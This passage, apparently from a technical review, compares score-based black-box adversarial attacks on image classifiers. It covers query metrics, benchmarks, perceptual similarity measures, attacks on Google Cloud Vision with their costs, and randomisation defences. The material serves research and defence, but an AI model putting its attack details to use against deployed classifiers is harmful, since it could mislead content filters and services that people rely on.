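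As a compromise, Huang and Zhang's TREMBA tests counted the full query budget once for each success by which an attack trailed the best one. In the example, A has 30 fewer successes than B, so its mean would be (60 × 200 + 30 × 10,000) / 90, or about 3,467, against 1,133 for B. This leaves out the ten images that no attack solved, which don't help show which attack is better. A's mean still depends on the budget, though, and would change if a stronger attack were added to the comparison.

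Moon and colleagues, like Ilyas and colleagues before them, also averaged query counts over the images that NES had attacked successfully. This is useful for measuring speed because it compares attacks on the same images, but it leaves out an attack's successes on images where NES failed.

### Medians and success curves

A median is less sensitive than a mean to a few very long attacks. If failed attacks are ranked as needing more queries than any successful one, the median over all images also stays the same when the query budget rises, provided more than half the attacks succeed. But the median doesn't reflect how many queries the harder half of the images need. Attacks A and B both have a median of 200 queries. The 80th percentile would show the difference between them, because B reaches 80% success at 3,000 queries and A never does.

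A curve of success against queries, S(q), keeps all this information by showing the share of images solved after q queries. In the example, both curves jump to 60% at 200 queries. A's then stays flat, while B's rises to 90% at 3,000. The curves show that the attacks are equally good with a budget of 1,000 queries and that B is better with a budget of 5,000.

The curve also contains the mean over all images, which equals the area above it:

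mean = Σ (1 − S(q)), for q from 0 to Q − 1

For B, all images are unsolved for the first 200 queries, 40% for the next 2,800, and 10% for the last 7,000. The total is 200 + 1,120 + 700 = 2,020, as before.

The curves of success rate against query count for two attacks can cross, in which case no single number ranks the attacks correctly at every query budget. In Guo and colleagues' targeted attacks on ResNet-50, SimBA-DCT had the lower median query count, but SimBA had succeeded on more of the images by the end.

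### Surveys of published results

Surveys cover more attacks, but the results they collect come from different tests. Bhambri and colleagues surveyed the field in 2019. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) covered 20 newer attacks in *Back in Black*, seven of them score-based: Square Attack, P-RGF, TREMBA, ZO-ADMM, ZO-NGD, PPBA and qMeta. They observe that papers introducing an attack often don't compare it with other leading methods.

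To show progress over time, Mahmood and Rathbun plot the number of queries each attack used on an ImageNet classifier against the attack's release date. They mark whether each attack was targeted and which norm it used. These marks prevent the most obvious errors in comparison, but attacks with the same marks can still differ in norm limit, target model and use of a surrogate. Their survey also gives a framework for deciding when two published success rates are comparable, based on what each attacker knew and which constraints applied. The framework can rule out unfair comparisons, but it can't replace the missing test under equal conditions.

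TREMBA and Square Attack show why such a test is needed. In the direct comparison by Yin and colleagues, which used targeted attacks on Inception-v3 and gave TREMBA a single surrogate, Square Attack performed far better. The two attacks' published means for untargeted attacks give the opposite ranking, with 61 to 183 queries for TREMBA and 211 for Square Attack, but TREMBA had four surrogates in those tests and was run against different networks.

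Suya and colleagues make a similar objection to the two earlier surveys of black-box image attacks they discuss. Those surveys pooled published results to name the best attacks, although the results came from incompatible settings and assumed different kinds of attacker.

### Baselines with less knowledge

A comparison is unfair if the new attack starts with more knowledge than the older ones, even if the older attacks are run again. Suya and colleagues found papers that gave a new attack access to surrogate models or other help that the older attacks did not have. Such a test measures the combined effect of the help and the new method.

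Square Attack appeared weaker than ODS-RGF, which uses surrogate models to choose the directions it tests. With surrogates of its own, Square Attack did well enough to overturn the ODS-RGF paper's claim. This shows that a comparison can mislead when only one attack has surrogates, but one reversal doesn't show how many other published rankings would change.

On VGG-19, TREMBA used about 14 times fewer queries than ordinary NES, but only 8 times fewer than NES with a starting image built using surrogate models. Giving NES that starting image reduced the ratio by almost half.

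Suya and colleagues also argue for comparing transfer attacks by running time. These attacks run on surrogate models before they send anything to the target. Researchers usually give them the same number of iterations, even though an iteration may take much longer in one attack than in another. With equal time instead, some attacks can complete more iterations and succeed more often. The same argument applies to query attacks that do a lot of computation locally, such as BASES.

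### BlackboxBench

The broadest attempt at a common test is *BlackboxBench*, which researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, released in 2023 and have since revised. They rebuilt 16 score-based attacks in one code framework, so that they differ in method but share the surrounding procedure. Each attack ran in targeted and untargeted mode under both norms, with perturbation limits of 0.03 for L∞ and 3 for L2. Untargeted attacks were allowed 10,000 queries and targeted attacks 100,000, because most targeted attacks would have failed within 10,000.

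For ImageNet, the researchers used 1,000 validation images, one from each class, and eight target models. Five had ordinary training: ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3, a ConvNeXt network and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The other three were adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. Together with tests on CIFAR-10, this produced 988 evaluations of score-based attacks, each pairing an attack with a target model in one setting.

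The success rate covers only images that the target model classified correctly before the attack. ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76%, so about 760 of the 1,000 images would count. The least accurate of the adversarially trained networks gets 43% right, which leaves about 430.

BlackboxBench includes neither ZOO nor AutoZOOM, so it can't be used to measure how much later attacks improved on them under equal conditions. An earlier description of the benchmark by SRIBD, a research institute in Shenzhen, lists seven score-based attacks, but not ZOO or AutoZOOM. The attacks in the benchmark most similar to AutoZOOM are NES and ZO-signSGD, which also estimate gradients from random directions.

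| Group | Attacks tested | Best performer |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | SimBA, Parsimonious, Square Attack, PPBA, BABIES | Square Attack |
| Gradient estimation | NES, Bandits, ZO-signSGD, SignHunter, AdvFlow, NP-attack | SignHunter |
| Queries combined with surrogates | Subspace Attack, P-RGF, BASES, CG-Attack, MCG | MCG, with P-RGF close behind |

In attacks on ResNet-50, MCG performed best overall in both targeted and untargeted mode. In untargeted L∞ attacks on this model, almost every method eventually reached a high success rate, so the main difference was how quickly they got there. Success rates rose fastest for MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack, and Square Attack and SignHunter led their own groups. AdvFlow also reached a high success rate, but only after many queries.

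The ranking within each group is more informative than MCG's overall first place. Square Attack and SignHunter had no surrogate, so comparing them with MCG has the problem of unequal knowledge that Suya and colleagues describe. MCG also supplies only a starting point and leaves the rest to an existing query attack, whereas Square Attack is a complete attack.

The developers also claim that the four leading surrogate attacks beat all others at every norm limit they tried. The figures don't support this at the smallest limit, 1/255, where MCG and Square Attack tied for the highest success rate at 31%. At the largest limit, 32/255, every attack except NES reached 100%.

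Mahmood and Rathbun date the first versions of P-RGF and TREMBA, two attacks that use surrogates, to June and November 2019. BlackboxBench describes surrogates as a new strategy that improved both the success rate and the number of queries from 2022, after most earlier attacks had improved only one of them. It cites P-RGF from a 2022 journal article, which may explain part of the apparent jump.

To check whether 1,000 images were enough, the researchers drew five different sets, again with one image per class. The attacks ranked in the same order, and their success rates and query counts changed little. Success rates vary little at this sample size because their standard deviation over C independent images is at most √(1/(4C)), or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images. For the 50 images in AutoZOOM's targeted test, the limit is 7.1 points. Results for individual images varied much more.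 Every attack failed on some images, and others required a great many queries. The researchers' pictures suggest that these images lie far from the boundary between their own class and any other.

### Which target models resist best

In *BlackboxBench*, ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 resisted most attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 did. Attacks on them generally took more queries and succeeded less often. Inception-v3 was sometimes just as resistant, for example to Bandits and Parsimonious, so the early papers that tested on Inception-v3 had not chosen an especially easy target. (The text names the "Tiny" version of ConvNeXt, while the list of models gives the "Small" one.)

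The researchers divide the mean number of queries per successful attack by the success rate, and treat a higher ratio as a sign of a more resistant model. This can make a model look more resistant even when the attack fools it more often. Suppose an attack fools one model on 60% of the images, using 200 queries each. It fools a second model on the same share with 200 queries each, and on a further 30% with 3,000 each. The ratio is 200 / 0.6 = 333 for the first model and 1,133 / 0.9 = 1,259 for the second, so the second would look almost four times as resistant. This problem affects the result for ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 less, because query counts and success rates generally supported the same conclusion.

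The researchers suggest this is because newer networks have smoother and less fragmented boundaries between classes. They base this on two-dimensional slices through the space of images, each passing through three photographs. The slices illustrate the idea but cover a tiny part of the space, and the tested networks also differ in architecture, training and accuracy.

### Copied and rerun baselines in STROKE

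Researchers in 2026 still mix published figures with new runs. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score-based attack that covers small parts of an image with thin coloured rectangles. The attack tests 25 random rectangles at a time and adds the one that lowers the true class's score most. Once the rectangles cover a set share of the image, it stops adding more and tries to replace existing ones with better ones.

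In their main table, Gupta and colleagues compare STROKE on 500 ImageNet images with three earlier attacks that also alter a small visible area. Patch-RS searches at random for a single patch, IMPACT evolves several irregular ones, and TPA, the weakest of the three, builds textured patches with reinforcement learning. The figures for all three come from the IMPACT paper, as Gupta and colleagues state. They also reran Patch-RS and IMPACT in some of the settings. The next table shows both sets of results for untargeted attacks with a budget of 10,000 queries. The mean query counts include each failed attack as 10,000 queries.

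| Attack, target model and area | Copied: success | Copied: mean queries | Rerun: success | Rerun: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT, ResNet-50, 2% | 96.4% | 1,044 | 95.8% | 839 |
| Patch-RS, ResNet-50, 2% | 93.6% | 1,408 | 92.4% | 1,557 |
| Patch-RS, ResNet-50, 1% | 88.2% | 1,990 | 83.3% | 2,406 |
| Patch-RS, ViT-B/16, 2% | 91.8% | 1,524 | 94.3% | 2,915 |
| Patch-RS, ViT-B/16, 1% | 86.2% | 2,175 | 82.1% | 3,589 |

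Gupta and colleagues call the Patch-RS reruns broadly consistent with the earlier figures. That is reasonable for ResNet-50 but not for ViT-B/16, where the mean query count at 2% nearly doubled even though the success rate rose. This difference affects STROKE's own claim, because its mean of 1,131 queries in that setting is 26% lower than the copied Patch-RS figure but 61% lower than the rerun.

STROKE's advantage over IMPACT on ResNet-50 looked larger against the copied IMPACT figure than against a rerun. STROKE averaged 796 queries, which was 24% fewer than the copied figure but only 5% fewer than the rerun. Even the 5% advantage depends on including failed attacks in the means. Without them, STROKE averaged about 646 queries per success and IMPACT about 437. STROKE has the lower mean over all images because it succeeded on 98.4% of them, compared with 95.8% for IMPACT.

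The difference in running time is much larger. On the same GPU, STROKE took 0.22 seconds per image, Patch-RS 0.77 and IMPACT 22.53. This difference matters much more to a developer who tests thousands of images on their own hardware than to an attacker who pays for each query.

The stated area also means different things for different attacks. Patch-RS and IMPACT had to keep each perturbation within the limit, whereas STROKE stops adding rectangles when the average over the whole batch reaches 2%, including images it has already attacked successfully. If STROKE succeeded on 90 of 100 images with 0.5% of their area covered, the other ten could reach 15.5% each before the batch average hit 2%, unless the attack first reached its separate limit on the number of rectangles. At 48 pixels and 25 queries per rectangle, this would take roughly 4,000 queries, well within the budget. Gupta and colleagues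 therefore describe the area settings as nominal, but STROKE's higher success rates may partly come from covering a larger area of the difficult images.

In targeted attacks, whether STROKE or IMPACT succeeded more often depended on the target model. At 2% and 10,000 queries, STROKE succeeded on 80.0% of images against VGG-16 and 70.8% against ViT-B/16, while the copied rates for IMPACT were 35.4% and 48.2%. On ResNet-50, IMPACT's rate was higher, at 57.8% compared with 43.0% for STROKE.

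STROKE's results also limit what can be concluded from BlackboxBench about newer architectures. In untargeted attacks at 2%, Gupta and colleagues needed an average of 653 queries for the large ConvNeXt-B network, 796 for ResNet-50 and 1,131 for ViT-B/16. On ConvNeXt-B, they succeeded on 99.6% of the images. A network that resists small changes spread across the whole image may therefore be no better at resisting a few visible marks.

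## How image similarity was measured

ZOO was meant to change a photograph as little as possible, whereas STROKE's rectangles are plainly visible. In 2017, Chen and colleagues wrote that the best way to measure similarity between an altered image and its original was an open question and might depend on the context. ZOO and AutoZOOM both minimised L2 distance. From 2018, most researchers instead set a limit on the norm of the change and counted any image within it as similar enough.

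### How much more a norm limit allows

If no value may change by more than ε, the squared changes of n values add up to at most n·ε², so

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε · √n

An L∞ limit of 0.05 allows an L2 norm of up to 0.05 × √268,203, or 25.9, on an Inception-v3 image, which has 268,203 values. ZOO's untargeted perturbations on the same network had a mean L2 norm of 1.199. The next table compares these figures with two L2 limits from later papers. Its third column shows how much each value would change, in steps on the 0–255 scale, if the norm were spread evenly over the image.

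| Perturbation on Inception-v3 | L2 norm | Steps per value | Multiple of ZOO's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box Carlini–Wagner, mean | 0.373 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| ZOO, mean | 1.199 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Bandits-TD and SignHunter, L2 limit | 5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| P-RGF, L2 limit | 16.4 | 8.1 | 14 |
| L∞ limit of 0.05, maximum | 25.9 | 12.8 | 22 |

The first two rows are averages that the attacks achieved, while the others are upper limits. In their L∞ versions, SignHunter, Parsimonious and Square Attack set every value of the perturbation to its allowed minimum or maximum, so they reach the last limit, a norm of 25.9, except where keeping pixels within the valid brightness range reduces it. NES moves in steps of 0.01 and can leave values in between. If the signs of its steps were random, the values would be spread evenly across the allowed range, with a norm of about 16.

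Attacks need fewer queries when they are allowed to change the image more. SignHunter's L2 limit of 5 allowed only a fifth as much change per value as its L∞ limit, and its mean rose from about 800 queries to 3,800, with failures counted at the full budget. When Moon and colleagues lowered the L∞ limit for Parsimonious from 0.05 to 0.01, its mean, calculated the same way, rose from about 860 to 3,600. The real increases would be larger, since the budget cut off the hardest images. ZOO's mean norm is only about a quarter of even these smaller allowances.

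Part of the fall in query counts after 2018 therefore came with looser limits on how much an attack could change the image. Looser limits do not explain the drop from ZOO to AutoZOOM, because both attacks minimised the same norm and AutoZOOM needed far fewer queries at equal distortion.

### AutoZOOM's per-pixel distortion

Tu and colleagues report a "normalized (per-pixel) L2 distortion" but give no formula for it. As the comparison with SimBA showed, the figure could be either of these:

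‖δ‖₂ / n or ‖δ‖₂² / n

The divisor is also unclear. An Inception-v3 image has 89,401 pixels but 268,203 colour values, and "per pixel" could refer to either.

The definition of distortion affects even comparisons within the paper. On targeted ImageNet attacks, AutoZOOM's distortion at first success was about three times ZOO's. This means its perturbations were about three times as long if the figure is the norm divided by n, but only about 1.7 (√3) times as long if it is the squared norm. The attacks rank in the same order either way, but the figures can't be placed in the table above.

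### What a norm leaves out

Changes to a photograph can look different even when they have the same L∞ and L2 norms. For example, three changes that each move every value by 0.05 all have an L∞ norm of 0.05 and an L2 norm of 25.9. If the change raises all the values, a viewer would see a slightly lighter photograph. If it raises or lowers each value at random, the viewer would see fine grain. If it adds the vertical stripes that Square Attack starts with, the viewer would see faint coloured stripes.

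Norms also don't depend on where a change lies. An L2 norm of 5 can mean a change of 2.5 steps in every value, which is very hard to see, or a change of 74 steps in every value of a patch of 10 × 10 pixels. The patch would stand out more against a clear sky than on gravel, and it would matter more on a face than in a corner. People also notice a change in green more readily than an equal change in blue, but the norm weights them equally.

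The norm can also be large when a change is barely noticeable. Moving a photograph one pixel to the side, for example, changes many values along every edge in the image.

Later papers therefore add other measures:

- SSIM (structural similarity) compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when they are identical.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from two images, and a lower value means they are more alike.
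- FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the overall statistics of such features in a set of altered images with those of a reference set, and lower is better.

Many papers also report PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), in decibels. This looks like a further kind of evidence, but it is the L2 norm on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀( √n / ‖δ‖₂ )

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and doubling the perturbation's norm lowers the PSNR by about 6 decibels. A perturbation with ZOO's mean norm has a PSNR of 52.7 decibels, and one that changes every pixel value by the full L∞ limit of 0.05 has a PSNR of 26.0 decibels. PSNR doesn't depend on the size of the image, so it's useful for comparing the older attacks with newer ones.

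### Evidence from people

An adversarial image must meet one of two standards. The weaker is that a person would still label it correctly, and the stronger is that a person could not tell it had been altered. Norm limits are a substitute for both, and a proper test of either would need human viewers.

The attack papers contain little evidence of this kind. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, state that norms match human perception poorly and cite a 2020 paper by Zhao, Liu and Larson that uses a perceptual colour distance instead. They also show example images in which attacks with a small L∞ norm leave more noticeable traces than their own attack does. The examples are persuasive illustrations, but Huang and Tang support their claim of better quality with automatic scores rather than a test on viewers.

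The reported scores also suggest that the norm-based attacks were allowed to make fairly large changes. PGD's average PSNR was 23.9. If PGD had changed no value by more than 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, its PSNR could not have been below 26.0, so by the usual formula its limit must have been at least 0.064. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether people would notice a perturbation as small as ZOO's.

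### ScoreAdv: similar to a kind of picture

ScoreAdv has no norm limit. It uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. The attack goes through the following stages:

1. The diffusion model removes some noise, guided towards a picture of the true class.
2. The attack shifts the result along a classifier's gradient, towards the target class.
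3. If the attacker supplies a reference photograph, the attack blends in a noisy copy of it, most strongly in the regions that matter most to the classifier.
4. When the picture is finished, the attack uses the gradient to improve the starting noise and begins again.

Huang and Tang used 1,000 steps and three rounds. ScoreAdv needs a model's gradients, so it is not a score-based black-box attack, despite the term "score-based" in the paper's subtitle. Its black-box results come from sending the finished images to other models, so it has no query count to compare with ZOO's.

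ScoreAdv fooled ResNet-50 on 97.6% of 1,000 ImageNet samples when it had that network's gradients. The resulting images fooled nine other networks 51.2% of the time on average, ranging from 40.1% for ViT-B to 65.3% for one of the MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolutions nor attention. When ScoreAdv used ViT-B's gradients instead, the average was 57.3%.

The images had an FID of 44.9, an LPIPS of 0.124, an SSIM of 0.832 and a PSNR of 30.8 dB, all better than those of the seven attacks in the comparison. That PSNR corresponds to a typical difference of about 7 per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. This is surprisingly close to the original for an attack that starts with noise, presumably in large part because the attack uses a reference photograph. Without a reference, there is no original to compare with, so similarity can only mean that the picture looks natural and still shows the true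 class.

### Searching inside a diffusion model

The attack in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* queries the target model and starts from a particular photograph. The diffusion model works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. The attack runs the last five of the diffusion model's 20 denoising steps backwards to get a noisy latent, then runs them forwards to remove the noise. Before the first forward step and after each of the five, an existing score-based attack such as NES or ZO-signSGD adjusts the latent, using the target model's scores for the decoded image.

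The attack applies a norm limit to the latent but does not limit the change in the final pixels. Each of the six adjustments may change a latent value by up to 0.1. The attack uses at most 360 queries per image if each adjustment is allowed 60, and at most 720 if each is allowed 120. It may use fewer, because an adjustment stops early if the decoded image is already misclassified.

Two optional additions change the diffusion model's target. Adaptive-target guidance pushes the image towards whichever class currently scores highest, excluding the true one, and uses one more query per step. Target-search guidance looks for a slightly altered version of the original class's text prompt and uses 61 more queries per step.

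The tests covered 1,000 ImageNet images and eleven target models. The next table gives the models' average accuracy after each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The first three attacks build their images on a surrogate model and use no queries. The last four rows use ZO-signSGD.

| Attack | Maximum queries | Accuracy left | FID | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photographs) | – | 89.4% | 57.8 | – | – | – |
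| DiffAttack | – | 39.4% | 65.4 | 22.5 | 0.664 | 0.143 |
| APA-GC | – | 17.7% | 72.0 | 21.1 | 0.667 | 0.220 |
| NatADiff | – | 34.3% | 66.1 | 9.1 | 0.179 | 0.738 |
| No added guidance | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 | 23.3 | 0.684 | 0.108 |
| No added guidance | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 | 23.3 | 0.685 | 0.107 |
| Target-search guidance | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 | 23.2 | 0.683 | 0.111 |
| Adaptive-target guidance, strong | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 | 21.6 | 0.640 | 0.164 |

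An accuracy of 12.1% corresponds to a success rate of about 86% on the images the models originally classified correctly, and an accuracy of 6.1% corresponds to about 93%.

The methods that worked best on pixels did not work best on latents. With 720 queries and no added guidance, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 24.1% and SimBA to 70.8%. The paper attributes this to the small query budget, which favours methods that change every latent value at once.

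The condition-guided attack offers a different kind of similarity, but there is no sign that working inside a diffusion model saves queries. Without its added guidance, the attack reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 5.3% after at most 720 queries. Ordinary Square Attack averaged 211 queries per success against the same network in tests by Yin and colleagues, though with a larger budget. The two tests used different images, and the 2026 paper doesn't include any score-based attack on pixels for comparison.

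The attack's images differ more from the originals in pixel values than an L∞ limit of 0.05 would permit. Their PSNR of 23.3 corresponds to a difference of about 17 steps per value, while the limit would allow a maximum of almost 13. Most of this difference probably comes from passing the photograph through the diffusion model rather than from the attack. SimBA's images had a PSNR of only 24.5, even though it changes just one latent value at a time and rarely succeeded.

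SimBA also did best on all seven measures that compare an altered image with its original, but a weak attack can easily score well on similarity. The paper's example images suggest that the stronger versions keep the objects, poses and backgrounds and mainly alter fine texture, such as that of the ground or a car's licence plate. Whether such an image is similar enough depends on the use, since a change to the plate matters much more to a system that reads plates than to one that classifies vehicles.

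### What the quality scores reward

FID needs particularly careful interpretation because it doesn't compare each image with its original. NatADiff generates a new picture of the class instead of editing the photograph, so its SSIM is only 0.179. Yet its FID of 66.1 is better than the 72.0 of APA-GC, which keeps the layout of the original. In a test of the condition-guided attack on ResNet-50 and ViT-B, raising the latent limit from 0.02 to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 78.9% to 22.4%, but FID rose only from 57.7 to 59.9. The images may have remained just as natural, or FID may be too coarse to detect the changes.

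FID values from different papers are not comparable either. DiffAttack has an FID of 48.6 in ScoreAdv's tests and 65.4 in the later ones. The ranking of attacks can also differ between papers. Huang and Tang found a much better FID for S²I-FGSM, a surrogate attack on pixels, than for NCF, which alters colours (51.0 against 70.9). In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, NCF has the better FID, 67.6 against 77.2.

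Making an image as close as possible to the original can also make an attack fragile. The same paper tested Latent-HSJA, a decision-based attack that starts from an image of another class and moves towards the original photograph along the boundary between the classes. Going from 360 to 7,200 queries improved its FID from 67.5 to 60.9, but ResNet-50's accuracy on the attack's images rose from 37.9% to 45.2%. The images lay so close to the boundary that many returned to the original class when saved as 8-bit files. ZOO's images could have the same weakness, since ZOO also shrinks the perturbation until the wrong class barely has the highest score.

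Without a pixel limit, an attack may also change the picture's true class. If it turns a wolf into something that looks like a husky, a classifier that answers "husky" has not made a mistake. The paper acknowledges that strong adaptive-target guidance can introduce features of the competing class. Moderate guidance without any adjustment of the latent left accuracy at 85.2% on ResNet-50 and 88.8% on ViT-B, so most of those pictures evidently still showed the original class. There is no such evidence for the strongest setting, which produced the 6.1% in the table, and only people labelling the images could establish how many of its successes are genuine.

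## Deployed services and the defences open to them

The ZOO and AutoZOOM papers report attacks only on networks that the researchers ran themselves. The AutoZOOM paper names Google Cloud Vision and Clarifai, two commercial image-recognition services, as reasons to study black-box attacks, but its query counts come from networks that returned every score at full precision, free of charge and as fast as a GPU could compute them. A company that sells access to a classifier can withhold some scores, round or otherwise alter the rest, charge for queries and limit how quickly it answers them.

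### Tests on commercial services

Two groups tested score-based attacks on Google Cloud Vision in 2018 and 2019, using far fewer images than the laboratory tests.

Ilyas and colleagues tried to make the service label a photograph of skiers "dog". The service's labels for the original photograph included "skiing" and "ski" but not "dog", so there was no "dog" score to raise. They therefore used their version of NES for attackers who see only the top labels, which starts from a picture of the target class. The finished image still looked like the skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. It also returned "snow" at 84% and "winter" at 67%, so the labels still reflected the setting. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, twice the limit in the group's ImageNet tests. The paper gives only this one example and no query count for it, so it shows that a targeted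 attack was possible but not how often one would work or how many queries it would need.

Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on 50 random images in 2019. The untargeted attack aimed to remove the three labels that the service had ranked highest for the original image. It succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 queries each, but with so few images the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 57% and 83%. LFBA, a decision-based attack, succeeded on 25% with the same number of queries when limited to perturbations no larger than the largest in a successful SimBA attack.

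In one example, the service's top labels for a picture of camera equipment changed from "camera accessory" and "product" to "weapon" and "gun", both at 94%. The service had already listed "gun" at 61% and "weapon" at 53% for the original picture, which makes the change less dramatic.

Researchers had already attacked commercial services through surrogate models. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested Clarifai with images they had built without querying it, and Ilyas and colleagues report that only 18% of the targeted images kept their target label. Papernot's group had also misled classifiers hosted by Google and Amazon. Unlike Cloud Vision, the Google product was one that customers train on their own data, and the group had trained it on small datasets such as MNIST. Cloud Vision is harder to imitate because Google trained it on its own large dataset.

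The two Cloud Vision tests apply to the service as it was in 2018 and 2019, and the company may since have changed the model and what the service returns.

### What a service returns

An ImageNet classifier in a laboratory returns scores for a known list of 1,000 classes. In 2018, Google Cloud Vision returned at most ten labels per image, and the number varied. Google did not publish a complete list of the possible labels, which Suya and colleagues say number in the tens of thousands. Clarifai returned scores for up to 200 classes.

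A service's scores can also add up to more than 100%, unlike softmax scores. The three highest in the camera example were 87%, 82% and 67%, which add up to 236%. Lowering one softmax score always raises others, but an attack on Google's service could lower "camera accessory" without raising any other label. Guo and colleagues therefore used the highest score among the three original labels as their loss, instead of a margin between two classes.

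Rounding affects some attacks much more than others. In the earlier ZOO example, the two test images gave log margins that differed by 0.0004. If that difference came entirely from "grand piano", which scored 0.0006%, the score would have changed by about 2.4 billionths. A service would have to return at least nine decimal places for the attacker to see the change. Square Attack makes much larger changes to the image, so its effects are more likely to remain visible after rounding.

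Hiding the lower scores doesn't protect every classifier. Clarifai's detector for "not safe for work" images has only two classes, so a single score gives the full output. Google Photos, by contrast, showed users labels without any scores.

On Inception-v3, NES needed about four times as many queries when it could see only the top score. A service that hides the other scores can't count on that increase to last, because top-score attacks have room to improve. The best one that Suya and colleagues tested in 2023 still usually did worse than an attack that ignores the score.

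### What the queries cost

In 2019 Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 images, according to Guo and colleagues. The next table applies that price to query counts from earlier tests. All but the last row come from laboratory models, and an attack on a real service would probably need more queries.

| Attack | Information used | Goal | Queries per image | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | all scores | targeted | 2,226,405 (mean) | $3,340 |
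| AutoZOOM, resizer | all scores | targeted | 14,229 (mean) | $21 |
| NES | all scores | targeted | 11,550 (median) | $17 |
| NES | top score | targeted | 49,624 (median) | $74 |
| NES | label only | targeted | 2.7 million (median) | $4,050 |
| Square Attack | all scores | untargeted | 211 (mean) | $0.32 |
| SimBA on Google Cloud Vision | returned labels and scores | untargeted | 5,000 (limit) | $7.50 |

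ZOO would have been too expensive for almost any practical purpose, whereas AutoZOOM would have cost about as much as a meal. Fees still restricted research. Guo and colleagues spent at most $375 testing SimBA on 50 images with Google's service, but they compared it with only one other attack there because some alternatives could have cost up to $150 per image.

A limit on the query rate slows an attack without making it more expensive. At one query per second, ZOO's average attack would take 26 days and AutoZOOM's about four hours. Square Attack's would take three and a half minutes, so a limit strict enough to stop it would also inconvenience many ordinary customers.

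### Random noise and random scaling

A service can also make its answers less useful to an attacker. The defences described here do this while the model is in use, without retraining it. The simplest adds random noise.

Random Noise Defense (RND), from 2021, changes every pixel value slightly at random before the image reaches the classifier. The usual noise levels are 0.01 and 0.02 on the 0–1 scale. ZOO changes a single value by 0.0001, a hundredth of the lower noise level, so the difference between the two scores it compares mostly reflects the noise. The noise also hinders attacks that make larger changes, because it can make a change that sets the attack back look like an improvement, and a search will keep that change.

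Random Logit Scaling, proposed in 2026, leaves the image alone and multiplies all the logits by a random positive number m, drawn afresh for each query. If two classes have scores p_i and p_j, their ratio becomes

p′_i / p′_j = (p_i / p_j)^m

The order of the classes stays the same, so the label does too. On the bagel photograph, the log margin between "bagel" and "guillotine" is 4.4. If m lies between 0.5 and 10, the service might return a margin anywhere from 2.2 to 44. An attacker who reduces the true margin to 4.0 will see a margin between 2 and 40, and can't tell from one answer whether the change helped.

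*Random Logit Scaling* compares the two defences on a ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images, untargeted attacks, an L∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | RND, noise 0.02 | Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 83.8% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| Bandits | 99.6% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 75.5% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
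| SignHunter | 100% | 52.2% | 24.5% | 21.4% |
| ZO-signSGD | 79.2% | 67.6% | 51.8% | 48.5% |

Random scaling does better than noise in almost every case, and the wider range does best. But the wider range nearly removes the scores. With m at 500, the bagel's log margin would be over 2,200, and a computer would normally round the score of "bagel" to exactly 1 and all the others to 0. Most draws from the wide range would have this effect on an image that the network classifies confidently, so in practice the customer receives only a label.

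When Square Attack succeeded against the wide range, it needed only 14 queries on average, compared with 74 against the undefended network. Nearly half the images were therefore misclassified after a few large, almost blind changes. Altering the scores can't protect such images, because it doesn't move the boundary between the classes.

RND reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 by 0.9 percentage points at the lower noise level and 2.1 at the higher. Random scaling had no effect on accuracy but made the confidence scores less reliable. This is usually measured by the expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's reported confidence and how often it is right at that confidence. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the error was 2.7% without a defence, 4.0% with scaling between 0.5 and 10, and 4.5% with the wide range. The paper states that scaling distorts calibration less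 than RND does. This holds for the narrow range against RND's higher noise level, which gave 4.5%, but not against the lower level, which gave 3.0%.

Attackers who know that a service randomises its answers can adapt to it, but this takes more queries. In a test on CIFAR-10 that allowed the adapted attack ten times as many queries, adaptation raised Square Attack's success rate from 57% to 83% against RND at the lower noise level, and from 40% to 55% against scaling between 0.5 and 10. With the wide scaling range, the rate rose only from 36% to 43%. According to the paper, an attacker with enough queries could eventually remove the effect of the randomness. The paper offers no guarantee of security.

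### Reshaping the scores

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, uses no randomness. It alters the scores so that progress towards a wrong label looks like a setback. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, give the rule for its simpler version, AAA-linear. If L is the true margin between the top class and the runner-up, the service returns scores with the margin

2 · ⌊L/τ⌋ · τ + τ − L

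The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and τ is the length of an interval, 6 by default. The margin is evidently in logits, since softmax scores can't differ by more than 1. If the true margin is 5, the returned margin is 6 − 5 = 1. If an attacker reduces the true margin to 4, the returned margin rises to 2, so an ordinary attack rejects the change. Across intervals, the returned margin still rises with the true one, so a customer sees higher confidence for clearer images.

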